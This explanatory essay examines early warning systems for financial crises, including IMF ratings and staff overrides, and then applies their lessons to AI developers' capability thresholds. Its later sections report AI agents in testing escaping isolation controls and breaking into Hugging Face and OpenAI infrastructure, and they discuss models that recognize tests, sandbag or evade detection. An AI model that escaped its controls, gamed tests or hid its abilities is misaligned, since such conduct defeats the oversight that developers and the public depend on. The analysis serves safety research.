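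The most damaging judgment was to leave advanced economies out of the ratings until 2009. Some senior staff and members of the Executive Board had suggested including them as early as 2003 and 2004. The evaluators could not fully establish why the IMF waited, but some senior staff told them it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments. The framework that staff eventually built for advanced economies would have rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007, using data available in 2006. Staff designed it with hindsight, so this doesn't prove that an earlier version would have worked.

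In Iceland, IMF staff's judgment failed even though there was no model result for them to overrule. The banking sector grew from about the size of the country's annual GDP in 2003 to almost ten times GDP within a few years. Investment banks and a member of the IMF's Board had raised doubts about the sector, but IMF staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable" in their 2007 report. The IMF then had no mission chief for Iceland (the economist who leads its work on a country) for about six months. In August 2008, two months before the banks collapsed, it issued two reports on Iceland, one fairly reassuring about the banks and the other alarming about the economy.

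Figures on credit growth and household debt were available, but IMF staff ignored or misread many of them, so a lack of data was not the main problem. The IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned in August 2005 that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to a crisis, but his concerns did not influence the IMF's work program.

The Independent Evaluation Office mainly blamed the way staff thought and their incentives. Staff were a close-knit group of macroeconomists who believed that crises were unlikely in countries with sophisticated financial markets, and they deferred to those countries' central banks and regulators. Several senior staff felt that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career." Staff faced no penalty for assessments that followed the prevailing view, even if those assessments proved wrong.

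Governments put pressure on IMF staff, but this pressure is harder to connect with the failure. Staff working on some large advanced economies described explicit pressure to soften their criticism, and governments occasionally asked the IMF to replace team members. The evaluators found no overt pressure from the United States, where the crisis began. They concluded that political constraints were not a major factor, with the possible exception of self-censorship. That is a large exception, because staff who expect a government to object may soften a warning before anyone asks them to.

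The evaluators also criticized economists for treating models as the only valid tool. They mostly meant models of the whole economy that gave banks little role, which are very different from a set of warning thresholds. But the criticism shows that replacing judgment with a model would not have solved the problem, because groupthink can also affect which model economists choose.

A 2006 evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that global forecasts built from the work of individual country teams tended to be consistently optimistic for some regions. A rating process that ends with the country team could have the same weakness.

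### How often staff override the models

Neither Ahuja and colleagues nor Wiseman and colleagues report how often country teams change a model's rating, or whether the changes make ratings more accurate. The closest public evidence comes from the framework that the IMF and the World Bank use to rate low-income countries' risk of debt distress.

*Getting Debt Sustainability Analysis Right* (Henning, 2026) describes how the IMF uses probit models to set thresholds for several measures of debt. The thresholds are stricter for countries that seem less able to carry debt. For payments on external debt, the threshold is 10 percent of exports for a country with weak capacity, 15 percent for medium and 21 percent for strong. Almost half of the capacity score comes from World Bank staff's opinions of the country's policies and institutions, so even the "mechanical" signal from these thresholds depends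 partly on judgment.

Staff then apply further judgment and change the signal in about 20 percent of cases, and they must explain why. Lang and Presbitero (2018), in *Room for discretion?*, used internal data on every such analysis from December 2006 to January 2015 to identify cases where the official rating differed from the mechanical one. The paper describes the decision-making as biased.

A staff override can be biased and still be right. To find out whether overrides help, a researcher would have to compare both the model's rating and the staff's final rating with what happened later. Suppose the model rates 60 countries as high risk and staff lower 20 of those ratings. If distress follows in 2 of the 20 and in 16 of the other 40, staff were good at identifying false alarms. If it instead follows in 8 of the 20, the rate is 40 percent in both groups, and the overrides only hid the risk.

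Staff have good reason to doubt any single alarm. Henning reports that the framework misses about a third of crises and gives false alarms in about a third of the other cases. At those rates, if 10 percent of countries were heading for distress, about 82 percent of alarms would be false. Someone who dismissed every alarm would be right more than four times out of five but would miss every crisis. An economist who remembers being right about most overrides may therefore have added nothing.

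In two of Henning's cases, the judgment that a country's debt was sustainable depended on an optimistic political forecast that its program would survive. In 2021 the IMF and the World Bank found Ghana at high risk of debt distress but still called its debt sustainable, provided the government carried out its plan to cut the deficit. Within a year, the government conceded that it needed a comprehensive debt restructuring. Kenya received a similar verdict in 2021, based on promised spending and tax reforms, and in 2024 a popular uprising against the tax measures disrupted the program.

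The bias can also run toward pessimism. Henning cites research by Pijus Virketis in which the IMF's forecasts for countries already restructuring their debts were much too pessimistic. Pessimistic forecasts mean larger losses for creditors and more relief for the debtor. Staff may therefore lean toward optimism or pessimism depending on what the rating will be used for, which makes a simple correction for optimism unreliable.

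Henning wants to keep judgment because more and more of what matters for debt is hard to model. He proposes separating political forecasts from economic ones and stating both clearly enough that events could prove them wrong. For the largest loans, one team would argue the optimistic case and another the pessimistic case before judges from management. These changes would create a record of errors, which the current system largely lacks.

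The IMF and the World Bank proposed their own reforms in 2026. The IMF's *Review of Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026) keeps the existing order of mechanical signals, then staff judgment, then a final rating. It adds a flag for how complete and reliable a country's debt data are, which would make it harder for a country to benefit from withholding unfavorable data. In June 2026, the research institute IISD (2026) expected the new framework to be formally approved that autumn and used from 2027.

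### Checking confidential ratings

The IMF doesn't publish results from the Vulnerability Exercise because they could move markets. Investors might sell a country's bonds if they learned it had just received a high vulnerability rating. Confidentiality may also make staff more candid. In their reply to the 2011 evaluation, IMF staff wrote of discussing vulnerabilities frankly, "at least in private when it is not possible to do so in public."

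Outsiders can check the models but not the ratings. Basu and colleagues show no results for individual countries. They stop their global and regional averages in 2014 and don't weight them by GDP, so that readers can't work out the ratings of large countries. They also calculate past risks with their latest model and leave out the ratings the IMF gave at the time. Their estimates for 2007 therefore come from a model built after 2008, and don't show what a country team concluded in 2007 or whether it had overruled the model in use then.

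In 2011 the IMF's managing director suggested that the IMF might publish large parts of the Early Warning Exercise, with suitable commentary and safeguards. Publishing the country ratings after a delay would address most of the concern about markets, since investors can learn almost nothing about a country's bonds today from a 2007 rating. The Independent Evaluation Office has already published a chart of the emerging-market ratings from September 2007. If the IMF released each round after ten years, with the model's rating next to the final one, anyone could count the missed crises and false alarms for both.

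## Warnings that prevent the crisis they predict

Even if the IMF published every rating, its false alarms would be hard to count, because a government that acts on a warning may prevent the crisis. Bussière (2013), in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, calls this problem an "impossibility theorem", since nobody can correctly predict a crisis and also avoid it. The argument has four steps:

1. Officials receive a correct warning and act on it.
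2. Their action averts the crisis.
3. The record counts the warning as a false alarm.
4. A useful system can therefore score worse than one that everyone ignores.

The fourth step follows from the other three. But the first two are claims about what governments do, and the third depends on how researchers define a crisis.

### How prevention changes the score

Suppose 100 of 1,000 country-years would end in crisis if nobody acted. A system flags 60 of those 100, along with 90 of the other 900.

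| | Nobody acts | Action averts half of the flagged crises |
|---|---|---|
| Good alarms (A) | 60 | 30 |
| False alarms (B) | 90 | 120 |
| Missed crises (C) | 40 | 40 |
| Correctly quiet (D) | 810 | 810 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 43% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 13% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 60% | 80% |

The system has helped prevent 30 crises, but its noise-to-signal ratio has nearly doubled. A worse system, with a ratio of 0.25, would score better in countries whose governments ignored its warnings.

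Refitting the threshold on this record could lead to more crises. Suppose 90 of the 150 alarms came from readings just beyond the threshold, and 30 of those 90 cases would have ended in crisis without action. If action averted half of those crises, the record would contain 15 crises in 90 cases, or 17 percent. An official who wants a warning whenever the risk exceeds 20 percent would tighten the threshold to exclude such readings. Without those warnings, nobody would act, and there would be 15 more crises over the next 1,000 country-years. At the next refit, the official would see a risk of 33 percent and loosen the threshold again.

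A ratio of 0.30 is still low enough to keep the indicator under the 1998 rule. But if action averted 53 of the 60 flagged crises, the ratio would rise just above 1, and the rule would discard the indicator as uninformative.

Preventing a crisis doesn't add to the number of crises a system misses, so prevention can't explain a system's failure to warn. For example, it can't explain why the signals approach missed most of the pre-crisis observations in Berg and Pattillo's test on the Asian crisis.

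### Do officials act on warnings?

Many published tests apply a system to years before it existed. Berg and Pattillo scored alarms for 1995 and 1996, but Kaminsky and colleagues didn't publish their system until 1998, so no government could have been responding to those alarms. Some governments may still have responded to the falling exports or reserves that triggered them. Boonman and colleagues cite Bussière and Fratzscher's view that some false alarms occur in countries that really were vulnerable but avoided a crisis through sensible policy.

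Bussière gives several reasons why officials might ignore a warning. Trust in the models fades along with memories of the last crisis. Borrowing reserves or raising interest rates has an immediate cost, while the benefit comes later. In earlier work, he and Mulder found that elections and unstable governments helped explain currency crises, which suggests that governments postpone unpopular reforms.

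The European Union offers some direct evidence of what happens after an alarm. Since 2011 it has had a procedure for identifying and correcting economic imbalances in member states. The European Court of Auditors' *Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure* (2018) found the procedure well designed but poorly implemented. The auditors criticized the "systematic non-activation" of its corrective stage, according to Agence Europe's *Macro-economic imbalance procedure is largely political, say EU auditors*. A later audit found that six countries had fully or substantially followed only about a quarter of the EU's economic recommendations to them between 2011 and 2018, Agence Europe's *Member states are not complying fully enough with country-specific recommendations* reports. Many of those recommendations had nothing to do with crises, so that share is only a rough guide to how countries respond to crisis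 warnings.

Döme and Sigmund find in *From Official Guidelines to Practice* that European bank regulators don't strictly follow the international rules for the countercyclical buffer.

Many governments built up foreign reserves in the 2000s, which Bussière considers suggestive evidence that they had learned from early warning models. They may also have learned directly from the Asian crisis, or bought dollars to hold down their currencies and help exporters.

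If officials act on a quarter of alarms and their action prevents a crisis half the time, the noise-to-signal ratio in the example rises only from 0.17 to 0.19. So although the impossibility theorem would hold if governments reliably heeded warnings, it probably explains little of the warning systems' poor record so far.

### When the indicator itself stops working

Berg and Pattillo note that a warning system that works at first may stop working after publication, because governments and their creditors react to its signals. They call this a version of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a statistical relationship may break down when policy changes, because people change their behavior.

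In the 1,000 country-years, the indicator still identifies the countries in danger, and only its record is misleading. Under the Lucas critique, the relationship between the indicator and the danger changes. If a central bank knows that investors watch its reserves, it may borrow dollars to lift them above the threshold. The reading then improves more than the country's real position, and low reserves become a weaker sign of trouble. Berg and Pattillo also point out that policymakers tend to respond to the most obvious indicators from the previous crisis. The next crisis may then come from something they weren't watching.

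Bussière's test suggests that this decay can be slow. In 1999 he and Mulder published a model of currency pressure with three variables: the past change in the real exchange rate, the current account, and short-term debt relative to reserves. The model helped shape the IMF's advice on how much countries should hold in reserves, so officials knew about it. Bussière applied it, without re-estimating it, to 19 emerging economies in the last four months of 2008. Almost ten years after publication, its predictions still had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual pressure, though the rank correlation was only 0.42.

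### When a warning starts the crisis

A public warning can also cause the crisis it predicts, if investors sell a currency or depositors empty a bank in response. This improves the system's score. If published alarms had caused crises in 9 of the 90 country-years that the system flagged wrongly, and nobody had averted a crisis, the noise-to-signal ratio would have fallen from 0.17 to 0.14.

The failure of IndyMac, a California savings bank, shows how hard it is to judge a warning's effect. On June 26, 2008, Senator Charles Schumer wrote to regulators that he was concerned about the bank's survival, and the letter became public. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion in 11 business days, and the bank's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (2008), called the run the immediate cause of the closure. According to the Sun Journal (2008), Schumer replied that the administration was "blaming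 the fire on the person who called 9-1-1".

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) largely supports Schumer. It found that the run affected when the bank failed, but that reckless lending was the underlying cause. In March, three months before the letter, the federal deposit insurer had estimated that IndyMac needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new investment to survive. A supervisory official claimed that the letter had put off a possible investor, but the head of that investment firm said it hadn't affected the decision. The supervisor's examiners had found many of the bank's problems over the years, yet the agency took no enforcement action until June 2008, so IndyMac is better evidence that officials ignore warnings than that warnings destroy sound banks.

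A well-designed warning might prevent a panic. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) models two investors who can each pull out of a bank now, pull out later or stay. Pulling out now pays 1. Staying pays 2 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. Pulling out later pays 1 if the bank survives and 1 − c if it fails, where c is a small cost. The bank may be strong enough to survive whatever the investors do, or too weak to survive at all. In between, it fails if either investor pulls out.

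Telling the investors at the start that the bank isn't hopeless doesn't rule out a panic, because each may still leave for fear that the other will. Suppose instead that a regulator promises to sound an alert a little later if, and only if, failure has become inevitable. If g is the probability that the bank is strong, waiting for the alert gains at least g on average and costs at most (1 − g)c. Waiting is therefore better whenever

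c < g / (1 − g)

With g at 10 percent, the cost of delay must be below 0.11. Both investors then wait, and neither leaves unless the alert sounds.

Basak and Zhou compare this alert to bank stress tests and to the debt analyses of the IMF and World Bank. The comparison with stress tests is stronger, because supervisors can examine a bank's accounts and announce in advance when they will publish the results. A system whose alarms are mostly false can't reliably limit them to cases where disaster is inevitable.

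Keeping warnings secret avoids triggering runs, but Bussière notes that results can leak and that other analysts can rebuild the model. He suggests publishing often, so that investors and governments adjust gradually as conditions worsen. That seems sensible for slow-moving country risks, but riskier for a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money in a day.

### Counting crises that did not happen

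Broadening the definition of a crisis is one way to give warnings credit for prevention. In the IMF's models of sudden stops and exchange market pressure, Wiseman and colleagues count an IMF loan as a crisis event if it is at least five times the country's quota. A quota is a member's financial stake in the IMF, based broadly on the size of its economy. A loan that large usually means the country was in serious trouble, even if the money arrived in time to prevent a collapse.

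Wiseman and colleagues concede that some of these loans address slow structural problems rather than a sudden loss of investor confidence. The delay between requesting a loan and receiving it also makes the event harder to date. Suppose 10 of the 30 averted crises in the example involved large loans. Counting them as crises lowers the ratio from 0.30 to 0.24. If 10 countries with no alarm also received large loans for structural reasons, the system appears to have missed 10 more crises, and the ratio rises to 0.27.

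The remedy also misses the best outcomes, because a warning still counts as a false alarm when a government heeds it early and never needs a loan.

Detken, Weeken and colleagues (2014) tried a broader remedy in *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer*. National experts added "would-be" crises to the record of European Union banking crises. These were periods when a domestic credit boom could well have caused a crisis if policy or an outside event had not intervened. This method can include crises prevented without a loan, but it depends on hindsight. An expert who regards rapid credit growth as dangerous will tend to see a would-be crisis wherever credit grew rapidly, and credit indicators will then seem to have predicted it.

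### Scoring without waiting for a crisis

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by scoring an indicator against damage that falls short of a crisis. Detken and colleagues describe a method that starts with banks' loan losses in the two years after each EU country's economy peaked, using data for 2007 to 2011. The fall in GDP explained more than 80 percent of the variation in losses, and the size of the earlier credit boom explained about 40 percent of the rest. The method was meant for setting the size of the capital buffer, but it could also test a warning indicator. Bad loans still appear in the data if a rescue keeps the banks open. But early action that stops the bad lending would also reduce the losses, so the method only partly solves the problem.

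Another approach compares warned countries that acted with warned countries that didn't. In the example, suppose officials acted on 75 of the 150 alarms, chosen without regard to the danger, and prevented every crisis that would have followed them. If 30 of the other 75 alarms were followed by crises, the system's true reliability is the 40 percent rate among these unheeded alarms.

Governments don't choose at random which alarms to act on. If they act mainly when the danger is greatest, the alarms they ignore will make the system look worse than it is. If weak governments are both less likely to act and more prone to crises, the ignored alarms will make it look better than it is. Elections on a fixed schedule could provide a fairer comparison, since they delay reforms but their dates don't depend on the danger. The comparison would still be imperfect, because an election can unsettle investors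 by itself.

A third option is to model the policy response. Detken and colleagues describe models that include bank capital as a variable, so researchers can estimate how likely a crisis would have been had banks held less. The estimates depend heavily on the model. In one set of simulations for the years before 2008, keeping the risk below the warning threshold required more than 2.5 percentage points of extra capital. When the model also allowed capital to dampen the credit boom, 1.25 points were enough to lower the risk substantially.

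### Testing the claim that "we prevented it"

All these methods need a record of who received each warning, what they did and when. Without one, the builders of a useless system can claim that every false alarm prevented a crisis. Bussière suggests wording warnings conditionally, to say that a crisis will happen unless the government takes a particular action. This is an improvement only if the warning names the action and a deadline. Otherwise, almost any later policy change could be credited with preventing the crisis.

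The claim that a warning prevented a crisis in a single country is more believable if the government acted after the warning, the action was large enough to matter, and the danger eased in the way that action should have eased it. If the danger faded before the policy took effect, the policy is a poor explanation for why no crisis occurred.

Bussière also writes that if governments heed the warnings, data from many countries should show far fewer crises and improvement in indicators such as reserves, and the model should fail to explain the crises that still occur. If warnings are self-fulfilling, the model should become more accurate, and crises may start when the indicators are at milder levels. The effect of heeded warnings is easy to confuse with a useless model in a calm decade. Few currency crises followed those of Argentina and Turkey in the early 2000s, but that could have been luck.

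The clearest test is therefore how often crises follow warnings that nobody acts on. In the example, a crisis should follow 40 percent of these warnings if the system is good and 10 percent, the base rate, if it is useless. Among 20 unheeded warnings, the good system would average eight crises and the useless one two. The useless system would reach five or more only about 4 percent of the time if the cases were independent. If all 20 warnings came before the same global shock, even eight crises would be much weaker evidence.

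## Setting thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

The companies that build the most capable AI models also use thresholds. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, its developer adds safeguards that a weaker model doesn't need. Economists fitted their thresholds to dozens of past crises, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Developers therefore rely on threat models, which describe how an AI system could contribute to great harm and what capabilities it would need.

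### How the thresholds work now

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026 describes four thresholds in words. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union and sorts most risks into three tiers.

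Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework pair them with early warning tests, each with an alert threshold meant to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. This is the closest AI equivalent to a crisis window because it allows time to respond.

The EU's AI Act instead bases its threshold on the computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

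| | Example of a threshold | What it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, tighter security | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group |
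| Google DeepMind | The model reaches the alert threshold for a critical capability level | A closer assessment and a response plan | Internal review bodies |
| EU AI Act | Training used more than 10²⁵ operations | Duties to assess and reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | The European Commission, which can hear objections and add other models |

The computation threshold is the easiest to apply. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of pieces of text the model is trained on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so its developer knows before training starts that the law will apply. But computation is only an input to a model's abilities. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability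 by two thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today could be matched in two years with about 10²⁴.

Capability is closer to the danger but much harder to measure. OpenAI uses tests as proxies for the dangerous ability and sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached the next tier. A high score doesn't prove that it has, although a low score can help rule that out. OpenAI then makes an overall judgment using other evidence as well, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. The tests resemble Osband and Van Rijckeghem's thresholds for reserves, which could identify safe countries but not the ones that would crash.

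At both companies, the people who decide work for the business that wants to release the model. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

### No catastrophes to fit

Suppose developers have tested 60 models and put extra safeguards on 12 of them, and no catastrophe has followed any of the 60. Then there are 12 false alarms (B), 48 models that correctly raised no alarm (D), and no catastrophes that were either predicted (A) or missed (C). The false alarm rate is 20 percent, but the hit rate is zero divided by zero, so the noise-to-signal ratio is undefined. It would be undefined at any other threshold too. The 12 may not all have been false alarms, since the safeguards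 could have prevented a catastrophe.

Threat models can still be right, and developers can check parts of them, for example by testing whether an AI model helps novices with laboratory work. But a catastrophe also requires that someone tries to cause one and that the safeguards fail. If the estimated probability of each of these three conditions could be three times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. Economists had a similar problem with rare financial crises, but they could at least count how often past alarms had been wrong.

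Economists drew their lessons about warning systems from currency and banking crises. Those lessons apply to AI by analogy, and each carries over only in part.

### Define the event first

Researchers who disagreed about when Sweden's currency crisis began also disagreed about which signals were good. AI developers disagree about the more basic question of how bad an event has to be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include a single incident that a model materially contributes to and that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Anthropic's policy focuses on the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses an event at least as bad as COVID-19 as the benchmark.

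An attack that killed 60 people would count under the first definition but not the second. A wave of small cyberattacks that cost $5 billion in total might not meet the $1 billion test, because no single incident was large enough. OpenAI notes that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same event could count under one of the company's documents but not the other.

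A precise definition helps less than one might hope, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A company also meets it if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. If progress normally multiplies a model's "effective" computing power by 9 in a year, twice that rate would multiply it by 9², or 81, in a year.

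In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the example, that factor corresponds to 76-fold progress in a year, while the threshold requires 81-fold. Although both organizations had the same data and a numerical definition, they couldn't be sure whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had done so by mid-July, but most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

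On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. One reason to allow forecasts is that much of the evidence comes late. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted in a November 2 filing that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. Forecasts give more lead time, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic has not published enough of them.

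The definition has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Edison's index stopped counting five of Malaysia's crises after new data arrived. A developer that revises a threshold as its models approach it similarly changes what counts as crossing it, and outsiders will also wonder about the motive.

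### Weigh misses against false alarms

Developers have often switched on safeguards without evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. That December the company said it was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, according to Coulton (2025). OpenAI now describes one of its safety margins as treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it.

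If a developer activates safeguards whenever it is less than 95 percent sure that a model is below the threshold, it treats a 5 percent chance that the model is above it as enough to act. Under the preference-based cutoff, F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss, that makes sense if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Few economists would choose such a ratio for a rise in interest rates, but it is modest if a miss leads to a pandemic.

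The frameworks do not state that ratio, nor do they define "cannot rule out" as a probability. One expert might mean a 1 percent chance and another 20 percent. The phrase also becomes less useful as models improve. If no test can rule out the danger for any new model, following the rule means always sounding the alarm. That may be the right policy, but the tests would no longer affect the decision.

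A developer can estimate at least one side of the ratio, the cost of the safeguard. OpenAI's new monitoring checks every piece of text a model produces and adds about 20 percent to the computation, according to Constantin. If the computation for a training run costs $500 million, monitoring costs another $100 million. If monitoring would prevent all the damage from an incident, it is worth using when the chance of a $1 billion incident is above 10 percent, or when the chance of a $100 billion incident is above 0.1 percent. So even when the cost of the safeguard is known fairly well, the cutoff differs by a factor of 100 between these two incidents.

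Some losses are larger and harder to estimate. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training and a hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, it loses its ability to do safety research and leaves the careless developers to set the pace. This concern is valid, but a company can always use it to argue against stopping, which is presumably why Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve such arguments.

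Anthropic has since shown that it will accept a large cost. On November 30, 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published that month by Anthropic's CEO (Amodei 2026), called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit the speed of AI development. Amodei rejects a complete halt but wants a slower pace across the industry, which would make caution less expensive for any one company.

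### Use more than one level of response

The Basel guide raises a bank's capital requirement gradually, so an error near the lower threshold has almost no effect. With a single cutoff, a small error can change the result. The difference between an acceleration of 1.97 and 2.0 determined whether Anthropic had crossed its most important threshold, even though the danger at the two values is nearly identical.

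Suppose instead that a company checked a growing share of its AI systems' internal work as progress accelerated, from none at a factor of 1.2 to all of it at 2.0. At 1.97 it would check 96 percent, so nobody would need to argue about whether the factor had reached 2.0. Anthropic's policy suggests something similar, that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder versions of the same protections. OpenAI's High and Critical levels and its three risk tiers are also graded, though with only a few steps.

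Some safeguards can't be introduced gradually. Half the security around a model's weights, the numbers that define it, may give much less than half the protection, because a thief needs to succeed only once and the developer can't recall the copy. Bank capital buffers can be introduced gradually, since a bank with half its buffer can still absorb half the losses.

Some protections now apply whether or not a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, organizes safeguards by whether OpenAI is using a model for research, giving it to its own staff, or releasing it to the public. Frontier models are trained without live internet access. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI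 training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues.

Like positive neutral buffers for banks, these rules protect even when a threshold fails to signal danger, but they also impose a burden when there is no danger. Thresholds matter less with these rules in place, but they are still useful because they can trigger further safeguards.

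### Did the thresholds warn of the July 2026 break-ins?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it. They got around controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

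OpenAI's thresholds had given a general warning, and by July the company had spent seven months planning as though new models could reach High. But an alarm that stays on for seven months gives little information about timing, much like the signals approach's standing alarm for Brazil in 1996. The High threshold also mainly restricts release, and the break-in happened before release, when OpenAI had reduced some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

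OpenAI's Critical level requires protection during development, but the company did not announce evidence that a model might have reached it until after the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might qualify, and treats that evidence as separate from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. The published thresholds therefore gave no timely alarm that would have led to tighter tests.

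OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what that model could do. A safeguard that depends on a capability estimate fails when the estimate is too low, which is when a company needs the safeguard most.

The thresholds have the weakness that economists found before Mexico's crisis. They may identify a dangerous situation without showing what will set it off. In July the agents were able to break in, the controls meant to isolate them failed, and they attacked a target that nobody had told them to attack. A capability threshold covers only the first of these. A defender could fairly reply that the thresholds were never meant to predict such an incident, since a break-in during a test is far less serious than the harms OpenAI's framework is about, and Critical describes what a model can do,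 not what it will try.

Individual tests, like thresholds, miss new kinds of trouble. Before the July break-ins, an OpenAI model designed for long tasks had behaved in ways that the company's existing tests did not catch, including looking for ways to act outside its isolated environment. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions rather than each action alone. Better scores on the new tests correlated with safer behavior in use. But the new tests are based on past failures, just as economists added short-term debt to crisis models after the Asian crisis, and the next failure may be of a different kind.

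Testing an AI for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm, unlike calculating a country's reserve ratio. A company that measures how well an AI can attack computers has to let it attack something, and the harm in July came from such a test.

### Models that recognize a test

A warning indicator is less reliable if the thing it measures can react to the measurement. Finance has this problem in a weaker form. A central bank may borrow dollars to make its reserves look better, but an economy doesn't behave differently in the months that economists study. An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would outside the test.

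Suppose a model would take a harmful action in 10 percent of real cases. It recognizes 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, so testers see a rate of 2 percent. If a later version recognizes 95 percent of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate drops to 0.5 percent. A developer with a threshold of 1 percent would reject the first version and approve the later one, although they are equally dangerous.

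Telling a model that the situation is real may not solve the problem. Suppose a model attacks a software project during a test, and attacks just as often when the testers replay the scenario and tell it that its target is a real, unrelated person.

That result would count against the comforting explanation that the model attacked only because it thought no real people were involved. It wouldn't rule that explanation out, because a model that disbelieved the statement would have acted the same way.

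If newer models attacked less often in the same replay but said more often that they were being tested, they might be safer, better at noticing tests, or both. Researchers can check this by comparing only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test. If attacks are also rarer in those runs, the improvement is more likely to be real. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so this comparison may still make the newer models look safer than they are.

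The same problem affects tests of ability, because a model might deliberately do badly. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The second of its tiers for loss of control includes the ability to reliably evade detection across many kinds of test. A model that reaches that tier may therefore be able to hide the fact, so the indicator becomes less reliable as the danger grows. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Anthropic's policy also warns that AI systems could manipulate the evidence once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments.

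Nothing comparable happens to the credit-to-GDP gap. A developer can respond by making tests more realistic, monitoring models in use or examining their internal workings, but the threshold plays a less direct role in each case.

### Record what was done, and every override

Developers need records to tell a prevented catastrophe from a false alarm. Anthropic has had stronger protections against weapons development since May 2025, and no catastrophe has followed. The protections may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop. Records of blocked requests, closed accounts and what those users tried next would help determine which is true, though much of this information would have to stay private.

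Overrides need the same treatment. Staff at the IMF and the World Bank must explain their changes to debt ratings, and Anthropic's rules similarly require it to track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in a Risk Report. Anthropic also publishes its old goals with their dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its reward program, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. It met the goal on October 6.

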